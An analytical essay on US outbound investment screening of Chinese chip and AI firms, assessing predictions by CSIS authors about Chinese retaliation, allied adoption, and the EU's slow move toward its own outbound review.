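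China has since restricted rare earth exports to the United States. The United States has restricted advanced chip exports to China, and each country has put tariffs on the other's products. The rare earth controls are asymmetrical in Benson and Allen's sense, because they restrict goods instead of investment. But they belong to a much wider trade conflict, and it would be hard to show that the investment rules caused any of them. The controls also suggest that Beijing became more willing to take economic risks than it was in the summer of 2023. The two governments agreed to a truce in 2025 and recently extended it into January 2027.

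The prediction that China would not respond in kind looks less secure. By October 2026 Beijing was building up its own outbound restrictions, according to Rhodium Group, whose analysts thought this could further strain the truce. Beijing may be retaliating, or it may want to keep Chinese technology and capital at home for reasons much like Washington's. If the second explanation is right, Benson and Allen's forecast would still hold, read strictly, because it was about retaliation. Chorzempa came closer to anticipating that possibility in the ChinaTalk interview, where he warned that China was studying how the United States used such tools and "might follow us in ways we don't like".

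## Would allies adopt similar rules?

Benson and her co-authors expected allies to need a lot of persuading, and allies have moved slowly so far. The European Union, whose plans Benson followed most closely, had not proposed an outbound screening law by mid-2026.

### Why allied support mattered

In their early 2023 CSIS commentary, Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde urged Washington to consult its allies properly this time, because it had issued the October 7 controls without allied support and the new rules would directly affect European companies. They cited Elmar Hellendoorn, a specialist in geoeconomics, who thought American screening could reduce the "appetite" of European firms for expanding in China. They did not explain how, but a European company with American shareholders or managers might well avoid a Chinese deal that could get those people into legal trouble.

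Washington also has less power over allied investors than over allied exporters. In their early 2024 CSIS commentary, Benson, Steinberg and Alvarez-Aragones describe how the Dutch government came to restrict exports of Dutch chipmaking machines to China. The United States threatened to use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which gives it power over foreign supply chains that include American inputs, and the Dutch eventually gave in. But a Dutch fund can invest in a Chinese start-up with purely European money, so to stop such a deal Washington has to persuade the Dutch government or offer it something in return.

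If allies don't adopt similar rules, their investors could replace American ones. A chip designer in Shanghai that can't take money from an American venture fund could sell the same stake to a fund in Paris or Tokyo. The company would be little worse off, but the American fund would lose its profit and American officials would lose a possible source of information.

If American investors mainly provide money, allied rules would not change much. Chinese AI companies now raise most of their money at home, so a company that loses an American backer will more likely turn to a Chinese investor than to one from an allied country. Allied rules matter more if Kilcrease is right that management help and contacts are the real concern, since an experienced European chip investor could offer some of the same help.

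### The G7 statement and the East Asian rules

The United States tried to make outbound investment a priority at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, three months before the order. The leaders recognised that "appropriate measures" to address the risks of such investment "could be important to complement existing tools", meaning controls on exports and inbound investment.

That wording does not commit anyone to act. In the sentence that Benson and Allen quote, the leaders named no country or technology and set no deadline, and "appropriate measures" could mean anything from a ban to a survey. The word "complement" was probably the most useful to Washington, because it implied that export controls might leave gaps, which critics of screening disputed.

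In their August 2023 CSIS commentary, Benson and Allen concluded that partner countries had "partially endorsed the potential utility" of the American tool and were waiting to see how it worked. A few months later, Benson, Steinberg and Alvarez-Aragones wrote more precisely that the G7 had recognised a possible use for screening but had not directly endorsed creating it in every member country.

The G7 still matters to European plans for economic security, but mainly for reasons other than outbound investment screening. The European Commission's strategy paper *Strengthening EU economic security* (December 2025) names the G7 as one of several forums for working with partners. The Commission wants to build on the G7's work on trade standards, with supplies of critical raw materials and chips as the first priorities.

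Benson and Allen also noted that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all have strong technology industries, already screened outbound investment. But they said these regimes differed significantly from the American one and that governments had seldom used them. They expected that bringing allies into an American-style system would take considerable political effort and a lot of leaders' time.

This somewhat weakens Benson and Putnam's earlier point that the idea was not so new. The existing East Asian rules show that a government can screen outgoing investment without driving away its technology industry, but they are little evidence of whether Japan or South Korea would stop its own investors from backing Chinese AI companies.

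### How European rules would differ

Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde predicted that any EU rules would differ from American ones in who applied them, which investments they covered and whether they singled out China. In January 2025, the European Commission asked member states to review their investors' deals abroad (*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63*). This is the best test of the prediction so far, but an imperfect one, because the recommendation isn't binding and covers only a temporary review.

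Benson, Steinberg and Alvarez-Aragones expected EU governments to adopt outbound rules slowly and unevenly, because national security is a matter for member states. The same had happened with inbound screening. The EU passed a law on inbound screening in 2019, but they reported that five member states still lacked the power to screen foreign investors in early 2024.

The outbound review has followed the same pattern. Each government decides how to carry it out, including whether investors must supply information or may do so voluntarily. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) suggests that a permanent EU system might also list sensitive sectors but leave the exact scope to governments. An investor might then face a restriction in one member state but not in another.

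The authors' prediction that the EU would concentrate on direct investment, such as buying a controlling stake or building a factory, has held up less well. The American bill they were discussing covered outgoing capital much more broadly. They expected the EU to be narrower because capital is hard to trace once it enters a market like China's, and because Europe has much less of it to invest.

The Commission did leave out non-controlling stakes bought purely for a financial return. But it included venture capital that brings intangible benefits, provided the investor has expertise in one of the chosen technologies or has previously backed companies working on them. It copied its list of benefits almost word for word from the 2023 Treasury notice, omitting only the standing a company can gain from an investor's name. The two sides therefore ended up closer than the authors expected, partly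 because the Treasury programme was so much narrower than the bill.

They wrote that a geographic approach to China was "not an option" in Brussels for the time being. The EU officially described China as a partner, competitor and systemic rival, and many European officials did not want to ostracise it. Benson, Steinberg and Alvarez-Aragones later added that the EU remained overwhelmingly focused on Russia.

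The Commission called its review "country-neutral", but it let governments prioritize some destinations based on their risk profiles, which can include violations of the UN Charter. Governments may also consider a country's history of acquiring technology. The first criterion fits Russia best and the second fits China, so a government could spend most of its time on Chinese deals under a rule that doesn't mention China.

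The Commission has since done something similar with inbound investment. In March 2026 it proposed requiring approval for certain large investments in batteries, electric vehicles, solar technology and critical raw materials. The requirement would apply only if the investor's home country held over 40 per cent of world manufacturing capacity in the sector. Dechert understands this threshold to be aimed mainly at China. The authors were right about how Europe would write its rules, but those rules may differ less from American policy in practice than in wording.

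### Collecting data first

Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde advised the EU to collect data on European investment in China before deciding anything. The little data that existed mostly concerned small transactions. They thought an investment's size mattered less than its sector and its effect on a technology's development, so adding up the money would not be enough.

Once it had the data, the Commission's trade department was to judge whether the investments had created risks for the EU or its allies. It would share its conclusions with partners such as Australia, Japan and South Korea, and with Washington through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. The Commission would propose a law only after these steps, and only if it still thought one necessary.

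They also wanted the EU to keep its work on outbound screening separate from its review of inbound screening, although the Commission had put both in the same paragraph of its plans for 2023. Combining them could damage the inbound reform and leave too little time to ask whether Europe needed outbound rules at all. They were happy for the same unit to handle both, because it also dealt with export controls and could avoid duplicating them.

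The Commission has largely proceeded in this order, though it may not have read their advice. In July 2023 it set up a group of national experts, who confirmed that member states did not systematically collect data on individual outbound investments. A white paper followed in January 2024. Governments were to consider whether their existing tools could deal with any risks, and the Commission asked for public comments.

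A year later the Commission recommended that the national reviews cover new and ongoing deals in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, as well as any completed since 1 January 2021. Governments would record who was investing, roughly how much, what voting rights the investor gained and whether key staff were moving as part of the deal. They would then assess the risk of each deal, which the US Treasury does not do. The Commission wanted progress reports by July 2025 and full reports by 30 June 2026.

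It had also considered biotechnology but dropped it after consulting governments and the public, leaving the same three technologies that the American programme covers.

The American and European lists both include AI, but they cover different models. The European review includes generative models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and smaller ones that rely heavily on biological data or have certain sensitive uses. It excludes a Chinese company whose ordinary business chatbot was trained with 10^24 operations. An American fund has to report an investment in that company, but a European fund could make the investment instead without European review. Allied rules would be meant to prevent this substitution.

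### Could an EU law have applied by 2026?

Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde wrote that an EU regulation could take effect "as early as 2026". This was a best case. They assumed that the Commission would propose the regulation in 2023, the same year they wanted the Commission to start collecting data. They allowed about two years for governments and the European Parliament to agree, and another year before the regulation applied. The Commission had still not proposed one by mid-2026.

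Others had lowered their expectations by early 2025. Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025), a law firm's commentary, predicted no further policy decision before the second half of 2026. Governments filed their interim reports in July 2025, but Dechert still called progress towards an EU system "gradual" a year later, because investment policy remains mainly a national matter.

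The reform of inbound screening is a better guide to how long a law might take. The Commission proposed it in January 2024. The final text appeared in June 2026 and governments have 18 months to implement it, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026). Changing a system that already existed will therefore take about four years. At the same pace, an outbound law proposed in early 2027 would apply from about 2031. The COINS Act's main provisions are due to expire at the end of 2032, so unless Congress renews them, the two systems might overlap for less than two years.

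It is also unclear whether the Commission wants a law. Its December 2025 strategy listed the outbound recommendation among its existing tools and did not include outbound screening in a long list of new measures. The Commission was more worried about European dependence on foreign supplies. Bermingham (2026), in *EU needs a ‘dedicated instrument’ to unwind China dependencies, trade chief says*, reported that by June 2026 the EU's trade chief wanted a "dedicated instrument" to reduce dependence on China, after Chinese export controls had put European industry under pressure.

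The Commission is expected to present a trade package on 9 December 2026. *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access* (Ma, 2026) describes plans to block some imports and diversify important supplies. The article, published in China's state-run Global Times, relays a Bloomberg report and mentions no plans for outbound investment.

The national reviews could still change the Commission's mind. The European Policy Centre's *Economic security tools* accepts that European rules have a gap, but the think tank hopes the reviews will show how big a problem this is, "if a problem at all". If governments find few worrying deals, the EU would have good reason not to legislate, and collecting data first would have prevented an unnecessary law.

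Huxiu's *81%在欧中企感到不安* (2026), a Chinese article on European economic policy, reports that Benson expected Europe's December 2025 measures to strengthen the Commission's economic intelligence. Her former co-author Ghiretti was more critical in the same article, saying that Europe had yet to move from technical defences against China to a strategic approach. They can both be right, because governments with better information may still disagree about how to use it.

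### Economic security in trade deals

Since 2025 the United States has also raised investment screening in trade negotiations. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) outlines a deal reached that August. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU and US Publish Joint Statement on Framework for Trade Negotiations*, the two sides agreed to cooperate on inbound and outbound investment reviews. The deal does not oblige the EU to ban any investments or require reports on them. The German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* notes that each side will keep its own economic security doctrine.

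There is little sign that much has come of this. In a joint statement in July 2026, BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) were still urging both sides to strengthen the cooperation on investment screening that the deal envisaged.

Washington's agreements with other partners vary. Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls and "investment security", according to *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative. Washington and Taipei deal with each other through two bodies, AIT and TECRO, which said in the preamble to their 2026 agreement that they intend to align more closely on economic and security matters. Neither phrase clearly refers to outbound investment.

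Bangladesh accepted a much stronger obligation than the EU, which has much more bargaining power. *Comparing the Economic and National Security Provisions* (2026) quotes the clause: if Washington adopts "a border measure or other trade action" for its economic or national security and notifies Bangladesh, the Bangladeshi government must, after consultations, adopt or maintain a supporting restriction under its own laws. It is doubtful whether a ban on outbound investment counts as a trade action, and Bangladesh is not a major source of capital for Chinese chip companies. But the clause shows how far a partner may go when it badly wants access to the American market.

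Washington is likely to put more pressure on allies to adopt similar restrictions. The COINS Act calls for the administration to engage with them on outbound investment, and Rhodium Group's analysts expect such a push. American negotiators would now have a harder case to make than in 2023, because the 2026 proposed rule is much broader than the narrow tool Benson and Allen had counted on to win allies over. European governments have only been reviewing deals, and have not yet agreed that those deals are a problem.
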